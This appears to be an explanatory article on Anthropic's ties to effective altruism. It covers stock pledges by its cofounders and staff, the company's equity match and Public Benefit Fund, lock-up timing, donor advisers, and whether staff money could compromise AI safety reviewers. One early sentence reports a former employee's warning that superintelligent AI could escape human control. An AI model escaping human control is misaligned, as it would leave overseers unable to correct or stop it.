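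The Wall Street Journal's analysis found other signers of the 10% pledge on Anthropic's staff. They include the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish report on the analysis. Madata.GR's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* (2026), a Greek report, also names the chief of staff Avital Balwit.

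Another signer, Jacob Coxon, left the company and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control. Effective altruists disagree about Anthropic, as his departure illustrates. Some work there because they think a safety-minded company should be at the frontier, while some of the company's harshest critics come from the movement. We therefore can't infer from a pledge whether its signer would fund groups that want to slow Anthropic down.

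It is hard to judge from a list of names how common people with ties to effective altruism are at Anthropic. One Anthropic employee in the EA Forum discussion of burner2's post identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. The employee thought Anthropic was much more EA-flavoured than almost any other large company, but much less so than actual EA organisations. This is one person's impression, and it may overstate how common effective altruists are there, because people who share an interest tend to notice each other.

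### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also gave people with EA backgrounds a formal role in its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders, without shares in the company, who can appoint some of its directors. When Anthropic named the first five trustees in 2023, all of them had some connection to EA or to the research institutes around it:

- Zach Robinson ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, and later became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
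- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell and spoke at several EA Global conferences. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Kanika Bahl runs Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has supported for many years.
- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy alongside Dario Amodei.
- Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

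Robinson's connection to effective altruism is beyond dispute, because he went on to lead the movement's central organisation. Bahl's is much weaker. Her charity received money from EA funders, but she had worked in global health before the movement existed. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic.

Matheny left the trust at the end of 2023 and Christiano left in April 2024. In March 2025, burner2 listed the three remaining trustees as Robinson, Shah and Bahl. Neither of Anthropic's next two trustees made his career in the EA movement. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

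The trust is better evidence of whom Anthropic's founders trusted in 2023 than of where their donations will go. The founders could have asked university presidents or retired judges to oversee the company, but they mostly chose people from a network they already knew. The trustees help choose the company's directors, but they have no say over what shareholders do with their shares.

### "A bit of an outdated term"

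The journalist Steven Levy asked about effective altruism for his March 2025 Wired profile of Anthropic. Daniela Amodei told him she was "not the expert" on it and did not identify with the terminology, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

The EA Forum post by burner2 appeared two days later. Its title borrows a phrase from OpenAI's board, which said when it dismissed Sam Altman that he had not been "consistently candid". In the post, burner2 accepts that the Amodeis need not call themselves effective altruists or present Anthropic as an EA organisation, but objects that the remarks would lead a reader to think the ties were slight. As evidence of closer ties, burner2 cites the early pledges, the shared house, the trustees, the EA backgrounds of many senior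 employees and the three EA-linked early investors (Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried). The post also cites Anthropic's first stated value, which is to maximise positive outcomes for humanity in the long run.

One of the harsher commenters thought it absurd for Daniela Amodei to disclaim expertise when her husband had started two of the movement's best-known institutions, and quoted a website for their 2017 wedding that described both of them as excited about effective altruism. Others objected that quoting a wedding page was a low blow, and that marrying an expert does not make anyone an expert. Quoting the page was impolite, but the page is relevant because it suggests that she knew the term well and liked it eight years before she told Wired that it was outdated.

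Defenders of the company replied that past ties to EA don't make someone a member today. Many of the ties are more than ten years old, from when EA was a small group of people who mostly talked about global poverty. Someone who joined that group could reasonably feel that today's movement, with its conferences, careers service and scandals, is something else. The defenders cited another early signer of the pledge, the 46th, who says he lost patience with the movement years ago. People can leave a movement without renouncing everything they learned there, as they can with a church or political party.

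This reply is convincing about the guest post and the group house, but less so about the ties that continue. Karnofsky is still married to Daniela Amodei and works at the company, and Dario Amodei, Brown and Clark are still on the public list of pledgers. Even so, anyone can keep the pledge and honestly decline the label. It is also possible to accept the defenders' argument about membership and still think the two women's answers left out too much.

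The Amodeis also had good commercial reasons to avoid the effective altruist label. Bankman-Fried had gone to prison for fraud, and many people in technology blamed EA for the attempt to remove Altman. A denial to a journalist is therefore weak evidence about private beliefs. A warm remark on a wedding website is not strong evidence either, since many of the guests were presumably effective altruists. The pledge is better evidence than both, because keeping it costs the signers money.

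Daniela Amodei made a better comparison in a later interview, when she likened EA to a political ideology that some people overlap with in certain ways without having a political affiliation. This fits what is known about her and her brother, who share many of the movement's ideas and are close to some of its leading people but do not claim to belong to it. Kaplan's story about the car ride, told a few weeks after the Wired profile appeared, is similar.

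### Sixty pledges and 5,300 employees

The Financial Times counted more than 60 current or former Anthropic employees who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50, though Madata.GR notes that the Journal's figure may include investors. The two counts are compatible because both are minimums, and they fall at the low end of Transformer's guess that dozens or even hundreds of employees had signed.

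Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed its shares, so the 60 signers would be 1.1% of its staff. The actual share must be lower, because some of the signers have left. At first sight, effective altruists seem to be a tiny minority, and Askell seems right that EA is not a theme of the organisation.

But 1% is a very high share compared with almost any other workplace. Even if all 11,500 signers worldwide lived in the United States, only about one American in 30,000 would have taken the pledge. Anthropic's rate is more than 300 times that, and would still be more than 150 times as high if half of the 60 signers had left. Some of this difference arises because young, well-paid graduates in San Francisco are more likely than other people to have heard of the pledge and to be able to afford it. Another technology company in the same city would be a fairer comparison, but the gap is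 so large that education and income are unlikely to account for all of it.

Nearly 30 people from Anthropic registered for the EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. Those four together employ many more people than Anthropic, so the difference per employee is even larger.

Google DeepMind is based in London, so attendance at a San Francisco conference is a poor measure of its staff's interest. Distance does not explain the low turnout from OpenAI, which is based in the same city as Anthropic. Excluding Anthropic's three recruiters hardly changes the result. The numbers are small and come from a single event, so they can support the claim that Anthropic attracts more effective altruists than its rivals do, but not a precise estimate of how many more.

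A count of pledgers also misses people with ties to EA. Daniela Amodei is not among the signers the newspapers named, though few people are closer to the movement's founders. The count may also miss employees who came to Anthropic from EA organisations, or who follow GiveWell's recommendations without having signed anything. But some signers may have lost interest in everything about EA except the giving.

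### Headcount and equity

AI safety funding depends less on how many effective altruists work at Anthropic than on how many shares they hold and how many they give away. Startups usually grant their first employees much larger stakes than later hires, to compensate for the risk that the company fails. Anthropic's first employees also joined when its mission was the main attraction, and Takvim reports that EA ideas influenced many of them. If the people with EA ties are mostly early hires, headcount will badly understate their importance.

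The size of this effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Leave the cofounders aside, and suppose that the first 200 hires own 60% of the shares held by staff and the other 5,100 own 40%. If 60 pledgers are spread evenly through the company, they own about 1.1% of the shares. If 50 of them were among the first 200 hires, they own

(50/200) × 60% + (10/5,100) × 40% ≈ 15%

The number of pledgers is the same in both cases, but in the second they have more than thirteen times as much stock.

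Pledgers may also give away a larger fraction of their stock. Suppose they donate half of their shares and everyone else donates 2%. Out of every 100 shares that staff own, early-hired pledgers would then give about 7.5 and all their colleagues together about 1.7, so about 1% of the workforce would provide 82% of the donated stock. If the pledgers were spread evenly across hiring dates instead, they would still provide 22%, because they donate a larger fraction of their shares.

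No public data show which of these cases is closer to the truth. One would need to know when each pledger joined, how many shares each received and kept, and how much everyone else plans to give. The company's giving programme offers one hint that staff who are not effective altruists also give. Infobae reports that about half of the staff take part in the equity match, which would be roughly 2,600 people. Even if all 60 pledgers took part, they would be only about 2% of the participants. But participants could be giving a handful of shares or most of a fortune, so this figure, like the other headcounts, doesn't show how much each group gives.

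The cofounders' position is clearer because their stakes are larger and better known. Earlier in 2026, Forbes estimated that the seven cofounders each held about the same share of the company. If they still do, the three who signed the pledge own three sevenths of the cofounders' stock, or about $60 billion at the listing price. That fits an estimate by The Economist, relayed by Madata.GR, that 10% of the three men's fortunes is about $6 billion.

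The same three account for about $48 billion of the $112 billion the cofounders have promised to charity. Adding Daniela Amodei, whose main tie to effective altruism is her marriage, brings the total to $64 billion. Four people out of 5,300, all with documented connections to effective altruism, therefore account for more than half of the cofounders' promised giving.

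## How much Anthropic stock is promised to charity, and how firm are the promises?

News reports often merge two separate promises of Anthropic stock. The seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, though they can change their minds. Employees have pledged some of their own shares under a programme in which the company matches gifts with more shares. TechCrunch estimated Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, that figure leaves out the cofounders' pledge. It includes the employees' pledges, the company's match and the Public Benefit Fund, a company-controlled fund that holds 846.8 million shares.

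### The cofounders' 80%

Each cofounder held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they held about 1,702 million, so the pledge covers

1,702 million × 80% ≈ 1,361 million shares

At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $113 billion, compared with the Associated Press's figure of $112 billion. Stock options may explain the gap, because the prospectus counts some of them as shares even though the holder still has to pay to exercise them.

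In January 2026, Fortune cited a Forbes estimate that each cofounder had about $3.7 billion, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. The pledge's value grew more than fivefold in ten months without anyone promising a larger fraction of their wealth. If the share price halves, the pledge's value will also halve without anyone breaking the pledge.

Fortune described the pledge as 80% of the cofounders' wealth, while later reports refer to 80% of their equity. The two are nearly the same while almost all their wealth is in Anthropic, but they differ once a cofounder sells shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sold shares in April 2026, when Anthropic arranged a sale at $25.91 a share, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. A pledge of their wealth would include the cash from that sale, unlike a pledge of their remaining equity.

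Neither version is legally binding. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the cofounders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The filing's wording is weak evidence about their sincerity, because lawyers write a prospectus partly to stop investors from relying on things the company can't guarantee. They would probably have used similar words for founders who were certain to give.

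Anthropic's cofounders can give away most of their ordinary shares and still outvote the public, so they mostly don't face the loss of votes that often stops founders of listed companies from giving away stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a separate company that they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Charities therefore already own some Anthropic stock, whether or not he donated it.

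### How the equity match works

Under the employee programme, Anthropic matches charitable donations of vested shares, meaning shares the employee has fully earned. It adds one share for each share donated by staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later, and three for each share donated by staff with earlier letters.

If an early employee gives 100 shares, charity receives 400, worth about $35,000 at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. If a later employee gives 100 shares, charity receives 200, worth about $17,500. An early employee who sold her 100 shares and donated the cash would give about $8,800, or less if she had to pay tax on the gain. The programme therefore gives even staff with no interest in effective altruism a good reason to donate stock rather than cash.

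Anthropic matches donations in Class N shares, which have no vote but otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary Class A shares. They generally convert into Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity that intends to sell should lose little by receiving them.

Some employees have already donated shares. Protos reported that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that staff donated in August 2026, and issued about 28 million Class N shares in October to settle it. Employees had given about 9 million shares if all their gifts qualified for a three-to-one match, or 28 million if all qualified for one to one. At the $71.43 a share implied by the company's accounts, those gifts were worth between $670 million and $2 billion.

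The match costs Anthropic no cash, but each new share slightly reduces every other shareholder's stake. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg therefore treats the match as a cost to investors.

### Rebuilding the employee estimate

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. Both amounts assume a price of $95, so they represent 242 million and 558 million shares. The match ratios then make it possible to work out how much came from early staff. If early staff pledged E million shares and later staff pledged L million,

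E + L = 242

3E + L = 558

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2E = 316, so early staff pledged about 158 million shares and later staff about 84 million. The match adds 474 million shares to early staff's gifts, bringing them to 632 million, or 79% of the 800 million total.

| | Shares (millions) | At $83 | At $87.64 | At $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early staff's pledges | 158 | $13.1 billion | $13.8 billion | $15.0 billion |
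| Match on those pledges | 474 | $39.3 billion | $41.5 billion | $45.0 billion |
| Later staff's pledges | 84 | $7.0 billion | $7.4 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Match on those pledges | 84 | $7.0 billion | $7.4 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Employee total | 800 | $66.4 billion | $70.1 billion | $76.0 billion |
| Cofounders' 80% | 1,361 | $113.0 billion | $119.3 billion | $129.3 billion |

The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and fell to $87.64 by the end of the third, still 5.6% above the listing price. Each $1 change in the share price changes the employee total by $0.8 billion and the cofounders' pledge by almost $1.4 billion. Adding the last two rows of the table could count some shares twice, because the cofounders are also employees and TechCrunch's $23 billion may include some of their shares.

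The calculation assumes that there are only two match ratios and that employees will eventually give every pledged share and receive the full match. Rounding in TechCrunch's figures could put early staff's part anywhere from 76% to 82%. If the plan caps the number of shares it matches per person, some pledged shares would go unmatched, and early staff must have pledged more than 158 million shares to produce the same total match.

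Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The group that qualifies for the three-to-one match is probably smaller than 940, because it excludes everyone who received an offer after mid-May 2024, though it may include some people who have since left. Less than a fifth of the workforce therefore seems to have pledged about 65% of the employees' shares. Averaged over everyone in each group, the pledges come to roughly 168,000 shares per early employee and 19,000 per later employee. Early employees' ties to effective altruism thus matter far more than their share of the workforce suggests.

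Early staff's influence also depends on who chooses the charities that receive the matching shares. In most workplace schemes, the company gives to the charity the employee chose. If Anthropic does the same, early staff would direct an estimated 79% of the 800 million shares. But Protos describes the match as a corporate gift, and published accounts don't make clear who picks the charity. If Anthropic chooses, early staff would direct only 20% of the shares, later staff about 10%, and the company the other 70%.

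### When does a promise become binding?

An employee who has pledged shares still owns them until she transfers them to a charity or a donor-advised fund. After that, she can't take them back.

Moving shares into a donor-advised fund doesn't guarantee that a working charity gets anything soon. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, but it sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. Donors normally get their tax deduction when they put shares into the fund, so they have no further tax incentive to pass the money on to charities.

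The amount charities receive each year depends heavily on the payout rate. Suppose all 800 million shares were in donor-advised funds at the 23 November price. If donors recommended grants of 5% of the money each year, charities would receive $3.5 billion a year, or $14 billion at 20%. Even the lower amount is about six times the $554 million that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for the whole AI safety field in 2025. Most of the money will presumably go to other causes, but a small fraction would still be large for AI safety.

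About 20% of Anthropic is now dedicated to the public benefit, counting earlier commitments, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*. The Public Benefit Fund has 5% of the fully diluted shares, the cofounders' pledge covers 8%, and the employees' pledges with their match come to 4.7%. These add up to just under 18%, and rounding or other gifts could account for the rest. But "dedicated" is too strong for the cofounders' 8%, the largest of the three parts, because they can withdraw it.

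### Why little can reach charities before spring 2027

Most holders are under a lock-up of up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. The cofounders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days. Both can end sooner if Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results.

| Date | Shares that become free |
|---|---|
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | Up to 10% of an eligible employee's holding |
| After the 2026 annual results | A further 35% |
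| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or by about 17 May 2027 | The rest, for most holders |
| Around 17 May 2027 | Part of the cofounders' shares |
| After the third-quarter 2027 results, or by about 18 November 2027 | The rest of the cofounders' shares |

The 10% and 35% steps come from the October filing, and IBTimes UK notes that they don't apply to everyone in the same way. Even an employee who qualifies for both can transfer less than half of her shares before spring. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the restrictions cover gifts as well as sales. Many employees also have stock they have not yet earned. Only about half of the $98 billion value of all outstanding options was vested at the end of June.

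Once the shares can be sold, donors and funds will probably spread their sales over months or years, because a rush to sell would lower the price and leave less for charity. The employee estimate covers 800 million shares, not many fewer than the 980 million in Anthropic's public offering, which raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic's stock is still much easier to sell than the meme coins Buterin gave away.

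A few gifts may come sooner. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that at least one cofounder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Someone who sold shares in April could pay for such a gift with the proceeds, without using locked stock.

### Will the donors follow through?

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He was talking about giving away whole fortunes, which is close to what the cofounders have promised. Most employees have promised much less, so his observation casts more doubt on the cofounders' $112 billion than on the staff's pledges.

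The obvious precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers are billionaires who promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, so a signer who has given very little by the age of seventy has not broken the promise. The cofounders' pledge has the same weakness, since without a deadline it could be decades before anyone can say whether they kept it.

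Soskis nevertheless expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they see AI as both extremely dangerous and enormously promising. Tallinn wanted to give quickly for a similar reason. Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell also committed to giving years before they were rich, by signing the Giving What We Can Pledge.

The same beliefs can also be a reason to delay giving. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, a fifteenth of the listing price. An employee who sold then and donated the cash gave far less than she could have given by waiting, and one who expects Anthropic to keep growing may decide to wait again next year. She could avoid this problem by irrevocably giving the shares to a donor-advised fund that keeps them, but the charities would still have to wait for their money.

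Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects Anthropic's staff to give faster than older donors. He argues that people in AI can already see its effects and are giving now. The August donations partly support him, since employees gave away hundreds of millions of dollars in stock three months before the listing. But Nash sells the donor-advised accounts that many of them use, so he has an interest in counting a deposit as a gift.

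Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, is more cautious. He told the Associated Press that distributing philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically once donors have it. He too has an interest in saying so, because his organisation matches donors with scientific projects, but his point is especially relevant here because hundreds of new donors will be looking for good projects at about the same time. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If Garg is right, charities will receive well below that amount for some years, even if every donor is sincere.

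The cofounders' first real chance to act on their promises comes around mid-May 2027, when part of their stock is due to be unlocked. A large transfer to a charity or donor-advised fund that month would be much better evidence of their commitment than anything they have said so far. Transferring nothing would prove little, since most of their shares stay locked until the autumn.

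## Who will advise Anthropic's donors, and who will receive their money?

From spring 2027, hundreds of people at Anthropic will be free to give away large amounts of stock while still working full-time on AI. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people in that position have seldom had time to learn much about the problems they might want to help with. Many will therefore ask an adviser or give to a fund that someone else manages.

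Charities are already planning for this. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose Wild Animal Initiative funds research on wild animal welfare, has got to know a couple of Anthropic employees. But his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more, according to KSL. He said that once people learn someone is about to become a billionaire, anyone who can find that person's email address or phone number gets in touch. This gives the donor another reason to want an adviser, who can turn most of those people away.

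### The main advisers

Coefficient Giving has the most staff and the longest record in AI safety. When Open Philanthropy took that name, it divided its work into funds for areas such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare. It invites outsiders who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join these funds. Coefficient's staff choose the grantees for donors who join the AI safety fund. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in a few years for global health and wellbeing, so wealthy outsiders are willing to use it.

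Longview Philanthropy offers a similar service to people giving more than $100,000. They can pay into private funds for frontier AI, nuclear weapons policy and digital sentience, which concerns whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Longview also provides personal giving strategies and helps with due diligence. It directed over $50 million in 2025 and began 2026 with six AI grantmakers. Its advertising on the EA Forum and early support from Open Philanthropy tie it closely to the effective altruism movement.

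Longview also runs a public fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That was no more than 3% of the money Longview directed. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which it says allows for riskier, more ambitious or confidential grants. This secrecy may well help some projects, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Longview and Coefficient support the same groups.

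Money given on GiveWell's advice would go to causes other than AI. Its top charities provide malaria medicines, bed nets, nutritional supplements and vaccines, mostly for children in poor countries. In July 2026 Coefficient increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected far more money for this kind of work in future.

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued that donors have reason to give early if a charity will receive much more money the following year, because their donations are worth more before the increase. For example, if a charity has $1 million now and expects $5 million next year, an extra $200,000 would add 20% to its budget now but only 4% next year. Given now, the money can also pay for the staff the charity will need to spend the larger sum well.

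The Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise large AI safety donors and offer funds they can give to, according to Transformer. It counts Coefficient and its peers as EA advisory organisations. That label is weaker evidence that Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project have ties to EA than Open Philanthropy's history of support is for Longview.

Daffy, a general financial service, holds a customer's shares in a donor-advised fund and sends grants to the charities the customer names. That customer may still take all her advice from GiveWell or Coefficient.

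### How new money can follow old advice

A donor can be entirely independent of Good Ventures and still add to the influence of the people who spend its money. The effect is easiest to see with numbers. In 2025 Coefficient chose about $400 million of the $554 million in AI safety grants that the funder bulletin lists. Suppose Anthropic's donors add $500 million a year, and a fraction f of it goes where Coefficient's staff recommend. The share of the field's money that Coefficient's staff choose is then

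(400 + 500f) / 1,054

If the new donors ignore Coefficient, the share of the field's funding that it guides falls from 72% to 38%. If they follow its advice on half of their money, the share falls to 62%, and if they follow it on all of their money, the share rises to 85%. The share falls only if Coefficient guides less than 72% of the new money, so almost doubling the field's budget could leave funding decisions more concentrated than before.

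Coefficient refers some donors to projects that Good Ventures has declined, so donors who follow its advice may still fund different work from Good Ventures. But its suggestions leave out any project its staff never looked at or didn't understand. Donors might find some of those projects by studying the field themselves, but busy engineers are unlikely to do so.

A donor who switches to another EA adviser may still fund many of the same researchers, because the few experienced grantmakers tend to know the same people. An adviser short of time may also treat an existing Coefficient grant as a sign of quality, and so repeat Coefficient's choices.

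EA advisers and their friends do disagree. In the EA Forum discussion of Longview's funds, one commenter recommended its AI fund but felt only barely positive about the work he expected its digital sentience fund to support. He worried that the fund would recruit people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious, when he thought the important questions were about the far future. The fund's manager replied that he had much the same goal but thought broader research and building up the field were among the best ways to reach it. Their dispute could change which projects get money, but both men assumed that donors should try to shape the long-term future, an assumption many philanthropists outside EA would question.

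### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic will also have its own money to give. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published a month before the listing, commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Giving away 1% of that in a year would exceed the total of all the AI safety grants the bulletin lists for 2025.

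The board can also add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the plan, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. If the company's value rises 50% above the baseline and the board adds the 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% and be worth 2.1 times what it was at the baseline.

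The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, not a charity, despite its name. Anthropic says it chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

This flexibility worries Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University. He pointed out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that nothing requires such a company to give any money away, and that Anthropic could take all of it back. A private foundation of this size would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year. Foundations must also list their grants in public tax returns, but the fund does not have to. Anthropic plans to report on its progress towards its mission, but the report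 might not name individual recipients.

The cofounders also have strong influence over the fund, because they hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters in the company that owns it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report, quotes the filing's description of them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and adds that ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence. The seven cofounders don't have full control, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint some of the directors. Still, the fund is unlikely to spend much on a cause that most of the cofounders oppose.

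In its announcement, Anthropic gave AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem the fund might tackle. It also mentioned $200 million that it had committed, before setting up the fund, to studying and addressing that problem, so the money is not the fund's first grant. It amounts to about 0.3% of the value of the fund's shares, and Anthropic says bolder approaches may be needed.

If Anthropic made direct payments, its choice of recipients would help show whether it was following effective altruist principles. Elon Musk recommended that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, they would be worth a little over $200 each at the listing price. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, said Musk's own plan to give every American child a SpaceX share worth about $150 would do nothing for anybody. An effective altruist would probably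 send the money to people in extreme poverty, for whom $200 goes much further. If Anthropic instead pays people who have lost their jobs to AI, it will be acting on some other principle, such as compensating people the industry has harmed.

### The first gifts

Many commentators expect Anthropic's money to go to EA causes. Alex Shultz's *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), a newsletter article from the day after the listing, describes the newly rich staff as open effective altruists, secret ones or at least curious about the movement. These categories are so broad that almost any employee could fit one of them. The reporting Shultz cites is better evidence. A New York Times writer who spoke to dozens of employees found that talk about the listing was most often about how to allocate the stock in their charitable accounts. TechCrunch reported that some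 employees had suggested they would give to EA-oriented organisations.

Those are plans. The table below compares them with gifts and commitments already on record.

| Recipient or purpose | Giver | Amount | Status | Usual EA cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on workers | Anthropic | $200 million | Committed before October 2026 | No |
| Host groups in the Claude Corps programme | Anthropic | At least $4 million in grants | Announced in June 2026 | No |
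| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million | Donated by March 2026 | Yes, AI policy |
| Campaigns for four politicians | Employees | $401,250 | Donated by March 2026 | Yes, AI policy |
| Charities, and possibly donor-advised funds | Employees | $670 million to $2 billion in stock | Donated in August 2026 | Recipients mostly unknown |
| Trump Accounts | At least one cofounder | Not announced | Planned | No |

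Claude Corps places fellows at nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the fellows and gives each of at least 400 host organisations $10,000 and free credits for its Claude models. Daniela Amodei hopes other companies or public bodies will copy the idea. The programme may do a lot of good, but it also introduces hundreds of organisations to Anthropic's product, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have chosen the programme by comparing results per dollar across causes.

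Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. The employees' political donations went to campaigns for Alex Bores, Valerie Foushee, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Transformer expects a large share of employees' money to go to politics. The Public Benefit Fund's ban on political giving covers only the shares the fund holds. Anthropic's staff can still donate, and the company could use its own cash to make another gift like the one to Public First Action.

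Apart from the two political entries, the gifts with known recipients look unlike an EA portfolio. A savings programme for American children is hard to defend on the movement's usual grounds, because most of those children are rich by world standards. But employees' gifts in August were the largest, at about three times the company's three commitments combined even at the low estimate, and their recipients are not yet known. Claude Corps is a poor guide to what the staff will do, because a company has commercial reasons for its choices that an employee giving away her own stock doesn't. Until the recipients of the August gifts are known, neither Shultz's prediction nor its opposite has much support.

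### Can a reviewer take money from the people it reviews?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, recommends that leading AI companies commission independent reviews of their safety claims. It requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Suitable reviewers might include the nonprofits METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

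Karnofsky, who led the revision, soon pointed out on LessWrong that many of Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic stock could still depend on donors who own a great deal of it. If its report lowered the share price, those donors would have less to give, and the reviewer's staff could recognize this without anyone threatening them.

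Critics also worry that some groups will get nothing. Transformer suspects that little of the money will reach PauseAI, Evitable or MIRI, all of which have been far more critical of AI development than Anthropic's staff are likely to be. It quotes an EA Forum commenter who predicted that donors in the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If so, money will keep flowing to groups whose work helps Anthropic look responsible, such as evaluators, alignment researchers and groups that propose moderate policies. The field as a whole could then become gentler towards the company without any group changing its opinions. Transformer expects lobbyists for unrestrained AI development to miss out too.

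Karnofsky's view of strategy adds to the suspicion. In the same post he argued for helping companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", which critics consider motivated reasoning. The argument suits his employer, but it is also sensible for someone who believes the companies won't stop, because they are more likely to adopt safety measures that barely slow them down. A donor who holds this view and one who only wants to protect her shares could make identical donations, so readers can't infer the motive from the list of grantees alone.

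Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her complaint is evidence that the group has gone without Coefficient's money, but not of the reason, which a rejected applicant is not well placed to know. Coefficient's staff may doubt that protests work.

Jaan Tallinn has a large stake in Anthropic, yet his fund supports MIRI, one of the company's critics. But he doesn't work at Anthropic. An employee who funded a campaign to close the company would have to face her colleagues, and might lose her job if the campaign succeeded.

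The claim that evaluators will soften their findings is still only a prediction. Transformer gives no example of a nonprofit changing a report to please an Anthropic donor, and most employees haven't yet been able to give much. But the money could damage public trust even if no one softens a report. The EA Forum commenter warned that critics could easily portray groups that take it as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". A fair report could then lose much of its influence because of who paid the author's salary.

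### What the recipients will accept

The organisations most likely to receive these donations had very different rules when Transformer asked in March 2026. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it usually applies much tighter limits in practice and has declined donations to protect its impartiality. As worded, the rule would still let METR accept a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has nothing to do with its work, so whether it would take such a gift depends on the stricter practice.

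Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI capabilities, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from these companies' employees. They may decline some gifts privately, but outsiders can't hold them to an unpublished rule. FAR AI and MIRI had a reason not to rule out such gifts, because refusing one could have cost them matching money from Tallinn's fund.

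The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from companies that develop the most advanced AI and, at present, from their employees. Transformer discloses that Tarbell accepts money from Longview, and Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. If Anthropic staff start giving through Longview and Coefficient, their money could reach groups that would have refused it directly, unless those groups' rules also cover intermediaries.

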